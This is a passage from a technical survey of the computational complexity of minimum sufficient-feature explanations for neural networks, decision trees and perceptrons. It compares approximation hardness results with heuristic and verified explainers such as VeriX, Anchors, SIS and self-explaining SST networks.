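The construction is fairly small when the gap is modest. With 784 features, k = 3 and a ratio of 2, a random colouring with six colours gives six chosen features different colours with probability 6!/6⁶, about 1.5 percent. Some family of about 2,150 colourings includes, for every set of six features, a colouring that gives them all different colours. Each colouring needs 20 copies of C, one for each choice of three colours, so the construction uses about 43,000 copies. But at k = 5 and a ratio of 2^k, a random colouring with 160 colours gives 160 chosen features different colours with probability about 10^(−68). The theorem allows this growth because the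 growth depends only on k, but the resulting network would be too large to store.

The theorem also applies to explanations, because sufficient sets at the all-ones input of a monotone network correspond to satisfying assignments. Therefore, unless FPT = W[P], no fixed-parameter algorithm approximates minimum worst-case sufficient sets of monotone networks within any ratio ρ(k).

Limiting the circuit depth to four does not make approximation much easier. The construction adds only two layers, an AND over colourings and an OR over choices of colours, so it turns an AND of ORs, for which finding k ones is W[2]-complete, into a circuit of depth four. Marx concludes that there is no fpt cost approximation with any ratio for these circuits, unless FPT = W[2]. This is compatible with the polynomial-time factor of about N^(1/3) that Chlamtáč and colleagues achieve at depth four, because their factor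 grows with the circuit size N even when k does not.

### An AND of ORs with a small minimum

Marx left hitting set open and expected that settling it would require some version of the PCP theorem. The first results were for dominating set, the problem of choosing the fewest vertices of a graph such that every unchosen vertex has a chosen neighbour. This is a hitting set problem in which each vertex and its neighbours form a group, so it also corresponds to an AND of ORs with one feature per vertex.

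Yijia Chen and Bingkai Lin proved in 2016 that no fixed-parameter algorithm approximates dominating set within any constant ratio, unless FPT = W[1]. In 2018, Karthik C. S., Bundit Laekhanukar and Pasin Manurangsi extended this to every computable ratio ρ(k) and showed that brute force is close to optimal under stronger assumptions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out approximation within any ρ(k) in time T(k) · n^(o(k)), for every computable function T. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly that no algorithm for SAT is substantially faster than trying all assignments, rules out time T(k) · n^(k−ε).

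The greedy algorithm for an AND of ORs is consistent with these results because its guarantee of k ln m + 1 features depends on the number of groups m as well as on k. For k = 5, it guarantees at most 35 features with a thousand groups, 70 with a million and 104 with a billion. The guarantee grows slowly with m, but it eventually exceeds any limit that depends only on k.

How soon this happens depends on the ratio. For ρ(k) = 2^k and k = 5, the limit is 160 features, and the greedy guarantee stays below it up to about 60 trillion groups. The hardness theorem therefore makes no practical difference to someone who would accept 160 features. For ρ(k) = k, again with k = 5, the limit is 25 features, and the greedy guarantee exceeds it beyond about 120 groups. The greedy algorithm may still return fewer features on a particular network, but no known theorem guarantees that it will.

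The hardness also holds for decision trees. The reduction of Ordyniak and colleagues constructs a tree whose sufficient sets are the hitting sets of a family of sets, so it preserves sizes as well as yes-or-no answers. Unless FPT = W[1], minimum worst-case sufficient sets of decision trees therefore have no fixed-parameter approximation within any ρ(k).

| Model and type of set | Ratios ρ(k) excluded | Assumption |
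|---|---|---|
| General network, worst-case sufficient | all, even when the minimum is 1 | P ≠ NP |
| General network, baseline-sufficient | all | FPT ≠ W[P] |
| Monotone network | all | FPT ≠ W[P] |
| Monotone network from a circuit of depth four | all | FPT ≠ W[2] |
| AND of ORs, or decision tree, worst-case sufficient | all | FPT ≠ W[1] |

The entries for networks follow from results about formulas, circuits and graphs. In the published inapproximability theorems for networks, such as those of Bassan and colleagues, the approximation factor is a function of the number of features n, and explanation size is not a parameter.

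### Using a solver to search for small sets

For worst-case sufficient sets in general networks, the parity-block instances are no longer hard with a perfect verifier. When k is small, the verifier also makes brute force possible. This takes one call per candidate set, or 2.4 trillion calls for sets of five features out of 784. However, the number of calls alone is a poor measure of the work, because a single large query can replace them all.

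As in Umans' proof, we give every candidate set its own copy of the completion and ask whether, for all values of the copies, at least one candidate keeps the decision. The answer is yes exactly when some candidate is sufficient. This takes a single call, but the question contains 2.4 trillion copies of the network. A useful method would also need to keep the question small.

de Haan and Szeider (2013), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP*, developed a theory of when this is possible. They ask which problems above NP have a fixed-parameter translation into one question for a SAT solver. Their class ∃ᵏ∀* contains problems of the form "is there an assignment with exactly k ones such that, for all values of the other variables, the formula is true?" They prove that Shortest Implicant Core, with the size of the core as parameter, is complete for this class. The reduction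 of Barceló and colleagues from Shortest Implicant Core to ReLU networks leaves k unchanged. Finding a worst-case sufficient set of at most k binary features is therefore also complete for ∃ᵏ∀*.

de Haan and Szeider give evidence against both ways of using a single solver call:

- If every problem in ∃ᵏ∀* had a fixed-parameter translation into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes, then NP would equal coNP.
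- If every such problem had a translation into a formula that is unsatisfiable exactly when the answer is yes, then the standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would reduce to unsatisfiability in subexponential time.

The second consequence comes from a way of making k smaller by using more features. Suppose we have to choose values for 300 variables. We can divide them into ten groups of 30 and create one feature for each of the 2^30 assignments to a group. Choosing values for all 300 variables then means choosing ten features out of about 10.7 billion. If k grew slowly enough with the original number of variables, a translation that took time g(k) times a polynomial would therefore take subexponential time in that number. De Haan and Szeider acknowledge that complexity theorists do not commonly assume that such translations are impossible, so this evidence is weaker than a result based on NP ≠ coNP.

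A small parameter sometimes reduces the number of solver calls. To find an equivalent DNF formula of size at most k, de Haan and Szeider's algorithm makes ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1 calls, or four for k = 5. A smallest equivalent formula contains exactly the variables that can affect the output. The algorithm first finds these variables by binary search and rejects if there are more than k. It then tests all formulas of size k over them in one call, on an instance 2^(O(k log k)) times the size of the input. This method does not work for explanations, because a feature that can affect the output need not belong to any minimum sufficient set.

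### Approximation with a solver

De Haan and Szeider's results concern exact minima, but the colouring construction extends them to approximation. Worst-case sufficiency is monotone in the set of held features even when the network is not monotone, so we can apply the construction to the condition "S is worst-case sufficient for f" in place of the circuit C.

A network cannot evaluate this condition directly, because it covers all completions, so the new network receives the completions as extra inputs. It has

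- a switch for each feature of f, set to 1 in the input we explain;
- a separate completion for each colouring and each choice of k colours, set to the original input x.

For each choice, the network evaluates f using the original values for features whose switch is on and whose colour is chosen, and that choice's completion for the rest. It outputs 1 if, for every colouring, some choice keeps the original decision. Each choice has its own completion, so if each can fail to keep the decision alone, all can fail at once, as in the single large question above.

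An explanation might include some completion inputs instead of the switches. To prevent this, we take the AND of k′ + 1 versions of the network that share the switches but have separate completion inputs. A set of at most k′ features leaves all the completion inputs of at least one version free, so for that version the explanation must rely on the switches alone.

The new network then has a sufficient set of at most k features if f does, and otherwise every sufficient set has more than k′ features. A fixed-parameter algorithm that used a solver to approximate the minimum within any ratio ρ(k) could therefore use the same solver to decide whether f has a sufficient set of at most k features. This result combines the arguments of Marx, Umans, and Barceló and colleagues, and is not a published theorem.

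For a monotone network, an algorithm that can call a general solver can find the exact minimum size by binary search. But a verifier that only checks whether a set is sufficient for the given network adds nothing, because one run of the network already does this. Marx's theorem therefore applies even to algorithms with a perfect verifier of this kind. It covers procedures that propose a set, check whether it is sufficient and use the result to choose the next one, as long as their total running time, including the calls, is g(k) times a polynomial.

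### Restricting the network as well

Since a small k is not enough, we might also restrict how features interact inside the network. A neural additive model of order r adds up the outputs of small networks, each of which takes at most r features. In the classic version, r = 1. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that, for some constant r, deciding whether a worst-case sufficient set of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for general networks.

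Checking sufficiency is already hard at order three. A small network can compute an AND of three literals, and the sum of many such networks is at least 1 exactly when at least one AND is true. The model can therefore represent any DNF formula with three literals per term. The empty set is then sufficient for the output 1 exactly when the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete to decide.

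*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* concludes from its theorem that the exact problem needs exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case. But Σ₂ᵖ-hardness only rules out polynomially many calls, assuming the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. An exponential lower bound needs a stronger assumption. The theorem also allows explanation size to grow with the input. For any fixed size k, about n^k calls are enough, regardless of how the features interact.

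Ordyniak and colleagues prove that, for a classifier given as a circuit, finding a minimum worst-case sufficient set is fixed-parameter tractable in the circuit's rank-width, a measure of the complexity of its connections that is small for tree-like circuits. The result also allows a constant number of majority gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. A decision tree in which one class has only ℓ leaves translates into a circuit of rank-width at most 3 · 2^ℓ, so a minimum set can be found efficiently when ℓ is small, even if the tree has many features. The result gives no comparable guarantee for ordinary neural networks, because their translation into circuits has no general bound on rank-width and may need a majority gate for every hidden unit.

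## Models and explanation types that can be approximated

An explainer has to check whether a set is sufficient and choose among the candidate sets. Both tasks are hard for general networks, but choosing is easy for perceptrons and checking is easy for decision trees. Another way to get a guarantee is to explain a model's average behaviour over many inputs rather than a single prediction.

### Perceptrons

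To find a minimum worst-case sufficient set of a perceptron, Barceló and colleagues sort the features. For an input with output 1, whose weighted sum reaches the threshold, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Score each feature by its weight if its value is 1, and by minus its weight if its value is 0.
2. Sort the features by score, highest first.
3. Hold features in this order until even the worst completion reaches the threshold.

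The worst completion sets each free feature to 0 if its weight is positive and to 1 if negative. For an input with output 0, the same method works with the signs reversed.

For the weights 5, −3, 2 and −1, the threshold 5 and the input (1,0,1,1), the weighted sum is 6, so the output is 1. The scores are 5, 3, 2 and −1.

| Features held | Lowest weighted sum | Share of completions that keep output 1 |
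|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 3/16 |
| {1} | 1 | 3/8 |
| {1,2} | 4 | 3/4 |
| {1,2,3} | 6 | 1 |

The minimum set is {1,2,3}. Holding a feature with a positive score raises the lowest sum by that score, while holding one with a negative score changes nothing because the feature already has its worst value. The lowest sum has to rise by 9, from −4 to 5, and the two largest scores add up to only 8, so no two features are enough. The same reasoning applies to every perceptron, so the algorithm has an approximation factor of 1.

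### Decision trees

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard for decision trees, but the minimum can be approximated well for worst-case sufficient sets. The input does not reach any leaf whose class differs from the decision being explained, so it has the wrong value for at least one feature on each such leaf's path. The features with wrong values form the leaf's group. Changing all of them leads to the leaf and flips the decision, so the group is a contrastive set, a set of features whose change can flip the decision while all others stay the same.

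If a set S contains no feature from the group, some completion makes exactly this change; otherwise, no completion reaches the leaf. S is therefore worst-case sufficient exactly when it contains a feature from every group, so the minimum sufficient sets are the minimum hitting sets.

The function (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3 has a tree that tests x3 first, then x1, then x2. At the input (1,1,0), the output is 1, and the tree has two leaves with output 0:

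- The path x3 = 1, x1 = 0 gives the group {1,3}.
- The path x3 = 1, x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives the group {2,3}.

The greedy algorithm picks feature 3, which is in both groups, and stops at the minimum set {3}.

We can list the groups in one pass through the tree. The greedy algorithm for hitting set then returns at most k ln m + 1 features by the standard analysis, where k is the minimum size and m is the number of leaves of the other class. With 200 such leaves and a minimum size of three, it returns at most 16 features. The logarithm is close to the best possible factor, because the reduction of Ordyniak and colleagues turns any hitting set problem into a tree with one such leaf per group.

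### δ-sufficient sets of the same trees

The greedy algorithm gives no useful factor for δ-sufficient sets, because the smallest of these can be far smaller than any worst-case sufficient set.

For a decision tree, we can still easily check whether a set of features is δ-sufficient by adding up the contributions of the leaves to get the exact probability, but choosing the set is hard. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that, for every fixed δ, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum δ-sufficient set unless P = NP. If δ is part of the input, even finding a subset-minimal set is intractable.

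They also show that both problems can be solved in polynomial time when every subtree shares at most a constant number of features with the rest of the tree. For monotone trees, subset-minimal sets can be found in polynomial time, because the probability can be computed and deleting features one at a time works again.

The gap between n^ε and n − n^ε features is hard to detect for circuits. Kozachinskiy shows that it is also hard to detect for decision trees unless SAT has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The circuit proof by Wäldchen and colleagues starts from SAT, but Kozachinskiy needs a different source of hardness because it is easy to find an input that a decision tree accepts.

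He uses exact hitting set, in which each clause lists k variables and is satisfied when exactly one of them is 1. Venkatesan Guruswami and Luca Trevisan showed that, for some fixed k, it is NP-hard to tell whether some assignment satisfies every clause or no assignment satisfies more than half of them. Each variable becomes a feature with value 1 in the input. Leaving the feature free represents setting the variable to 1, and fixing it represents 0.

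For each clause, a small tree reads the k features and an extra bit z. It outputs 1 if exactly one of the k features is 0, or if all of them are 1 and z is 0. With z free, the probability of output 1 depends on how many of the clause's features are free:

| Free features in the clause | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 7/16 |

The probability keeps falling after that, and it is at most 1/2 if z is fixed. It is therefore highest when exactly one feature is free, which means the assignment satisfies the clause.

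The full tree first reads an odd number of selector bits, which choose a clause at random. Holding some of these bits fixed in an explanation could favour clauses that the explanation satisfies. To prevent this, the tree outputs 1 immediately if most selector bits are 0, and otherwise goes on to the chosen clause. The selector bits are all 1 in the input, so holding any of them fixed makes the immediate output of 1 less likely.

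With 1,000 clauses, the tree needs 11 selector bits. If some assignment satisfies every clause, we can reach a probability of ½ + ½ · ¾ = 0.875. If no assignment satisfies more than half of them, the probability stays below 0.845 whichever features we fix.

To widen this gap, the final tree runs many copies, each with its own features, and outputs 1 if the fraction of copies that output 1 is at least halfway between the two probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 11,400 copies are enough to raise a probability of 0.875 above 0.99 and lower any probability below 0.845 to under 0.01. Taking the OR of the result with a long AND of extra bits then turns the gap in probability into a gap in explanation size, as in the proof for circuits.

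Each repetition adds little to a circuit's size, but a decision tree needs a new copy below every leaf of the previous one. The tree's depth grows like log² m for m clauses, so its size grows like m^(log m), up to constants in the exponent. Because this growth is quasi-polynomial, the theorem needs an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. The tree in the example would have more than 2^125,000 leaves. The proof shows hardness for large enough trees but gives no hard instance of practical size.

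### Linear models with a tolerance in the probability

For perceptrons and δ-sufficient sets, computing the exact probability that a set of features keeps the decision is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, but choosing the features is easy. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, under uniform completions, the k features with the highest scores keep the decision with the highest probability of any set of size k. In the four-feature example, {1,2} keeps the decision with probability ¾, and no other pair does better.

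Finding the exact minimum is still intractable under standard assumptions, because sampling cannot distinguish a probability just above δ from one just below it. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore accept a minimum set for any threshold δ* within ε of δ. Their algorithm picks δ* at random from that range and uses binary search to find the shortest sorted prefix whose sampled probability reaches δ*. The search tests only about log n prefixes, so δ* is unlikely to fall very close to any of their probabilities. The running time is about n/(ε²γ²), up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the allowed probability of failure.

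Suppose a user wants a probability of 0.95 but will accept 0.93. Running the algorithm with δ = 0.94 and ε = 0.01 gives a set that keeps the decision with probability at least 0.93 and is no larger than the minimum 0.95-sufficient set. If the user insists on 0.95, the algorithm must be run with a higher δ, and the set may be much larger than that minimum. For general networks, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that allowing a small tolerance in the probability does not make approximation possible.

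The polynomial running time can still be impractical. Subercaseaux and colleagues note that the computation is already heavy with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. For these values, their formula requires hundreds of millions of random completions at each of about nine search steps.

The sorting argument also depends on the distribution. Suppose a perceptron has weights 5 and 3 and threshold 8, and both features are 1. If the first feature is 1 with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.5, fixing the first preserves the decision half of the time, while fixing the second preserves it 99 percent of the time, so the feature with the lower score is the better choice. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open the problem of finding minimum sets for such distributions. They prove that, for linear models with independent features, a δ-sufficient set is subset-minimal if no single feature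 can be removed. Deleting features one at a time therefore finds subset-minimal sets for these models, given the probabilities, although it can fail for decision trees.

### Votes of trees and perceptrons

Combining several models affects these guarantees differently. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study ensembles that classify by a majority or weighted vote. For a fixed number of trees, they list all minimal contrastive sets in polynomial time and then find a minimum hitting set with an NP oracle.

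Replacing the oracle with the greedy algorithm gives a polynomial-time approximation. In a forest, an input reaches one leaf in each tree, and these leaves together determine the vote. Combinations of leaves that have compatible paths and produce the other class play the same role as leaves of the other class in a single tree. With t trees of L leaves each, there are at most L^t combinations, and the greedy factor is about t ln L. Three trees with 100 leaves each give at most a million combinations and a factor of about 14. A forest of 100 such trees could have 10^200 combinations, which is too many to list.

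Perceptrons lose their advantage in much smaller ensembles. Bassan and colleagues show that checking whether a set of features is an explanation is coNP-complete for an ensemble of two perceptrons, and that finding the exact minimum is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five. Two perceptrons can express a subset-sum problem because one can test whether a weighted sum is at least t and the other whether it is at most t. The hardness depends on weights with many digits. With small integer weights and a fixed number of perceptrons, dynamic programming over their running sums can check a set in polynomial time.

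A vote of five perceptrons is a network with five hidden threshold units. The theorem is about exact minima and does not rule out approximation, but it shows that the sorting algorithm does not extend to networks with even a very small hidden layer. Limiting the number of voters does not help for networks either, because a vote of several networks is equivalent to a larger network.

### Explaining a model over a whole domain

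A global explanation uses one set of features S for all inputs. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues define its value v(S) as the probability that a random input x gets the same class as a second input z, drawn at random from the inputs that agree with x on S. The set S is globally δ-sufficient if v(S) is at least δ.

Holding more features never lowers this value. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs with given values on S belongs to class 1. Two random inputs from this group are in the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Holding another feature splits the group into smaller ones. Because this expression is convex in p, its average over the smaller groups is at least as large as its value for the original group.

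For a single decision, the value is just the probability of one class, which can fall. The function (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3 shows the difference under uniform inputs:

| Features held | Single decision at (0,1,0) | Global value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| {1} | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| {1,2} | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 0.875 |
| all | 1 | 1 |

Holding x1 makes the decision at (0,1,0) less secure, but the gains at other inputs more than compensate.

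Bassan and colleagues prove two more properties for independent features. The value of global sufficient sets is supermodular, which means a feature's gain never shrinks as we hold more of the others. In the table, adding feature 2 raises the value by 0.063 when we hold only feature 1 and by 0.125 when we hold features 1 and 3. The value of global contrastive sets is submodular, which means gains never grow. This follows from the first property because the contrastive value of S is 1 minus the sufficient value of the features outside S. Neither property holds in general for single decisions, even under the uniform distribution.

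Because the global value is monotone, deleting features one at a time finds a subset-minimal set. Bassan and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time for any network when the distribution comes from a finite dataset. The network classifies each row once, and the remaining steps use only the table of rows and labels. The explanation therefore describes the network's behavior only on those rows. If a feature such as a customer number has a different value in every row, fixing it identifies the row, so that feature alone has a global value of 1.

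Submodularity allows a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the feature with the largest gain, to approximate the minimum global contrastive set. Bassan and colleagues obtain a factor of order ln |D| for a dataset D with independent features. This bound is much weaker than it looks, because the features are independent only if D contains every combination of the values they take. With r binary features that vary, D has at least 2^r rows, so ln |D| is at least 0.69r. The bound is therefore at most a constant factor better than the factor of r achieved by returning all r features.

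For global sufficient sets, they state a factor of order

1/(1 − κ) + ln(v(all) / min v({i})),

where κ is 1 minus the smallest ratio, over all features, of the gain from adding a feature last to the gain from adding it first. This formula cannot be right as printed. Supermodularity makes each ratio at least 1, so the first term is at most 1. With two classes, v is never below ½, so the second term is at most ln 2. The greedy algorithm would then have a constant factor for every binary classifier.

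A counterexample has 108 uniform binary features: x1, x2, seven switches and 99 votes. If all seven switches are 1, the output is the majority of the votes, and otherwise it is x1 XOR x2. The set {x1, x2} has a value of 0.992. However, holding only one of x1 and x2 does not increase the value, while holding a vote increases it slightly. For δ = 0.9, the greedy algorithm therefore holds all the votes and switches before x1 and x2, and returns 108 features instead of two. Adding votes can make the ratio between these two sizes as large as we like. Some first gains are zero, which leaves their ratios undefined, but a slight bias in x1 and x2 makes these gains positive without changing the result. Inverting the ratio in the definition of κ would remove the contradiction, but the bound would then be infinite or very large in such cases.

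Bassan and colleagues report that no bounded approximation factor is possible for single decisions of neural networks unless P = NP, even when the dataset contains one point. Finding any contrastive set can amount to finding a satisfying assignment, so no factor is achievable at all for these sets. For sufficient sets, returning every feature always gives a factor of n, so "bounded" can only mean independent of n. The padding argument for baseline-sufficient sets rules out every factor n^(1−ε), which is a much stronger result.

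A good global set does not avoid these limits, because its guarantee is an average. In the 108-feature example, some inputs have all switches set to 1 and a majority vote that differs from x1 XOR x2. For such an input, holding x1 and x2 fixed preserves the decision with probability only 1/256, although the same set has a global value of 0.992.

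## What heuristic explainers guarantee

An explainer can guarantee that the set of features it returns is sufficient, or that the set is close to the minimum size. Either guarantee is easy to meet alone, since the set of all features is always sufficient and a single feature is never too large. For general networks, no polynomial-time algorithm meets both on every input unless P = NP. Practical explainers therefore lack either one of these guarantees or a useful bound on their running time.

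### Deletion with a verifier

Deletion starts with the full set of features and considers them one at a time, removing each only if a verifier confirms that the remaining set is still sufficient. Alexey Ignatiev and others described such a procedure in 2019, and *VeriX* (2022) applied it to image classifiers.

VeriX and its successors query the verifier only about inputs near x, where each free pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. The feature sets they return are sufficient within that range but may not be outside it. Each feature still requires one query, so a 10 × 10 pixel image takes 100 queries and a 50 × 50 image takes 2,500. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) compares VeriX with a method that needs only one query for a different kind of explanation, and attributes the difference in how their running times grow to the number of queries.

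If the verifier answers every query, the result is subset-minimal. If a query times out, deletion has to keep the feature being tested, so the set stays sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives an example using a small network for breast cancer data with nine input features. The verifier proves that six of the features can vary together without changing the prediction, finds that the prediction can flip when feature 6 also varies, and times out on features 7 and 9. Deletion returns {6,7,9}, but the verifier has proved only feature 6 necessary in that set.

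Even with a perfect verifier, the order of the features can ruin the result, as the earlier function with a long AND showed. A version with 785 features is

f = z OR (y₁ AND … AND y₇₈₄)

at the all-ones input. If deletion tries z first, it returns all 784 y features, although {z} alone is sufficient.

VeriX orders the features by sensitivity and tries the least sensitive ones first, but this can still lead to such results. Suppose the network computes f by taking the larger of the AND of the y features and 0.9 · z, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0.5. Changing z to 0 leaves this score at 1, while changing any y to 0 lowers it to 0.9. The heuristic therefore tries z first, the only choice that fails. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls the dependence on order circular, because a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation should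 reveal.

A random order almost always works for this function, since deletion goes wrong only if z comes first. But random orders can fail on other networks. Suppose 784 features are divided into 28 blocks, each with one feature z and 27 features y. A block passes if its z is 1 or at least 14 of its y features are 1, and the network outputs 1 if every block passes. At the all-ones input, the minimum set is the 28 z features. In a random order, each block has an even chance that deletion reaches z while at least 14 y features are still held, in which case it frees z and ends with 14 y features in that block instead of z alone. The resulting set has 210 features on average, and even the best of 1,000 random orders typically gives about 106.

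### Anchors and sufficient input subsets

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and others introduced Anchors in 2018. It starts with no features held fixed and adds one at a time, keeping the few candidate sets that seem most likely to preserve the decision. It estimates this probability by sampling values for the other features, and stops when a candidate reaches a target such as 0.95 with enough samples to make an error unlikely. With high confidence, the resulting set is δ-sufficient for the sampling distribution, but Anchors does not check whether the decision holds for every possible setting of the other features.

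A search that tests many sets needs more samples per set than a single check does. A 28 × 28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the probability, checking all of them with a total error of at most 1 percent would take about 4,560 completions per set, compared with 220 for a single rough check. Anchors reduces the number of samples by drawing most of them for the leading candidates.

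Adding features one at a time can also miss a small set, as it does for the earlier function of 108 features. That function outputs x1 XOR x2 unless all seven switches are 1, in which case it outputs the majority of 99 votes. On the input where x2 is 0 and every other feature is 1, holding x1 and x2 fixed preserves the decision with probability 0.996. Holding only one of them leaves the probability at 0.5, while holding a vote raises it slightly. Even with exact probabilities, a search that keeps the ten best candidates would therefore collect votes and switches until it had about 22 features, although x1 and x2 alone are enough.

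SIS, short for sufficient input subsets, comes from a 2019 paper by Brandon Carter and others. It works from the full input downwards and uses a baseline:

1. Mask the features one at a time, each time choosing the feature whose masking leaves the network's confidence highest.
2. When all features are masked, restore them in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

With 784 features, the first step takes 307,720 runs of the network. The returned set is baseline-sufficient because SIS has checked it by running the network on it. It is also minimal in the weak sense that masking any one of its features takes it below the threshold. To see why, suppose the set has k features. Before restoring the last one, SIS had a set of k − 1 features that was below the threshold. SIS had chosen the best single feature to mask, so masking any other one would also fall short. Masking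 several at once might still leave a sufficient set, because baseline sufficiency is not monotone.

SIS has the same problem as VeriX on the network with the score of 0.9 · z. Masking z does not lower the confidence, so SIS masks it first and restores it last. With a threshold of 0.8, SIS returns the 784 y features, although {z} alone has a confidence of 0.9.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) tested how often the two methods return sets that are sufficient for every input within a small range. They used 100 images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

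| Dataset | Anchors, sufficient | SIS, sufficient | Anchors, time | SIS, time | Verified method, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 22% | 0.6 s | 323 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0% | 1.2 s | 554 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 17% | 6% | 0.1 s | 95 s | 10,235 s |

Each free pixel could change by only 0.01 at most, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The low rates show that someone who reads an Anchors or SIS set as a guarantee will usually be wrong, at least for these networks. They do not show that the methods fail at their own tests, since neither is designed to provide this kind of sufficiency. SIS was also no faster than verification on MNIST.

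### Networks that explain themselves

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the network to output a sufficient set along with its prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training (SST). A second output gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the explanation is the set of features whose number is at least 0.5.

During training, each input passes through the network twice. The second pass keeps the selected features and replaces the others, and the training loss adds up three terms:

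- the error of the original prediction;
- the error of the second pass in reproducing that prediction;
- the sum of the second output's numbers, which penalises large sets.

The replacement values can come from a fixed baseline, random sampling, or an adversarial attack, depending on the kind of sufficiency wanted. The attack repeatedly adjusts the free features in the direction most likely to change the prediction. It only approximates the worst case, but running a verifier at every training step would be far too slow.

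For images, Bassan, Eliav and Gur compared SST networks with ordinary networks explained by Anchors and SIS. They used a feed-forward network for MNIST and larger convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of test images for which an attack on the free pixels failed to change the decision.

| Dataset | Method | Share of input held | Faithfulness | Time per explanation |
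|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 0.11 s |
| MNIST | SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 4.34 s |
| MNIST | SST | 1.42% | 99.28% | about 10⁻⁶ s |
| CIFAR-10 | Anchors | 20.88% | 86.47% | 0.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SIS | 0.87% | 84.64% | 195 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SST | 12.99% | 90.43% | about 10⁻⁵ s |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 20.29% | 88.94% | 119 s |
| ImageNet | SIS | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262 s |
| ImageNet | SST | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 10⁻⁴ s |

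SST is clearly faster because it produces the explanation along with the prediction. On MNIST, it also finds the smallest sets, with about 11 pixels against 18 for SIS and 70 for Anchors. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, SIS finds smaller sets, and Anchors or SST finds more faithful ones. SST training raised accuracy by 0.15 percent on MNIST but lowered it by 1.96 percent on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 percent on ImageNet, and it takes about twice as much computation.

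The sizes do not show which method comes closest to the minimum. The SST sets explain different networks from the other sets, and training those networks against attacks may have made their minimum sets smaller. Reporting how often the empty set passes the same test would also help, since a robust network may keep its decision with no pixels held fixed.

Anchors scores 97.51 percent on MNIST here but only 25 percent in the earlier comparison, even though each pixel can change by more here (0.12 rather than 0.01). The two comparisons use different networks and different tests. An attack can miss an input that flips the prediction, so the faithfulness figures may overstate how often the sets are sufficient. A verifier that uses approximate bounds may fail to confirm a set that is sufficient, so its figures may understate it.

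The results depend just as much on the kind of sufficiency tested. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur set the free MNIST pixels to zero, the Anchors sets preserved the decision for 16 percent of the images and the SIS sets for 46 percent. A version of SST trained with this baseline preserved it for 96.5 percent, but its sets contained 23.7 percent of the pixels and it lost 1.26 percent in accuracy.

The text experiments used the language model BERT on film reviews (IMDB) and on sentence pairs that may or may not imply each other (SNLI). With a mask token as the baseline, SST sets preserved 98.05 percent of the decisions on IMDB and 95.88 percent on SNLI. SIS sets preserved 97.89 percent on IMDB but only 49.29 percent on SNLI. Here the SST sets were larger, at 29 percent of the words on IMDB against 23 percent for SIS, and 39 percent against 13 percent on SNLI.

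### What the theorems leave open for trained explanations

The inapproximability theorems apply to explainers that must handle any given network. SST chooses the network as well as the explanation, so training might avoid the hard cases. In principle, a self-explaining network can even be designed so that its explanations are provably sufficient. For example, if it computes its prediction from five fixed features and ignores the rest, those five are worst-case sufficient for every input, and no search is necessary. The theorems do not rule out less trivial designs with the same property.

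SST does not guarantee that the set it selects is sufficient, because its prediction still depends on the whole input. The training loss measures sufficiency on average over the training data, so it can be low even if the sets for some inputs are insufficient. The size penalty also does not rule out a smaller sufficient set. A user who needs a guarantee can check the set with a verifier, but producing the explanation then takes as long as the verification.

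The table compares the guarantees of the four procedures. "None" in the last column means that no factor better than the trivial one, about n, holds for every network and input.

| Procedure | What it checks | Provably worst-case sufficient | Subset-minimal | Approximation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a verifier | every completion in the chosen range | yes, within that range | yes, if no query times out | none |
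| Anchors | random completions | no | no | none |
| SIS | one baseline | no | no, but no single feature can be masked | none |
| SST | nothing after training | no | no | none |

### The largest networks with provable sets

Most recent work on provable sets aims to make verification easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge neurons that behave similarly and run deletion on the resulting smaller network. For each class, this network outputs a range that contains the original network's score, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, they test whether the completion that caused the failure also changes the original network's prediction. If it does, they keep the feature; otherwise, they split some of the merged neurons and try again.

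Given enough time, this method returns the same set as ordinary deletion. It cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 31 to 20 minutes on CIFAR-10 and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB. The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 units, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 4.2 million weights, based on its listed dimensions.

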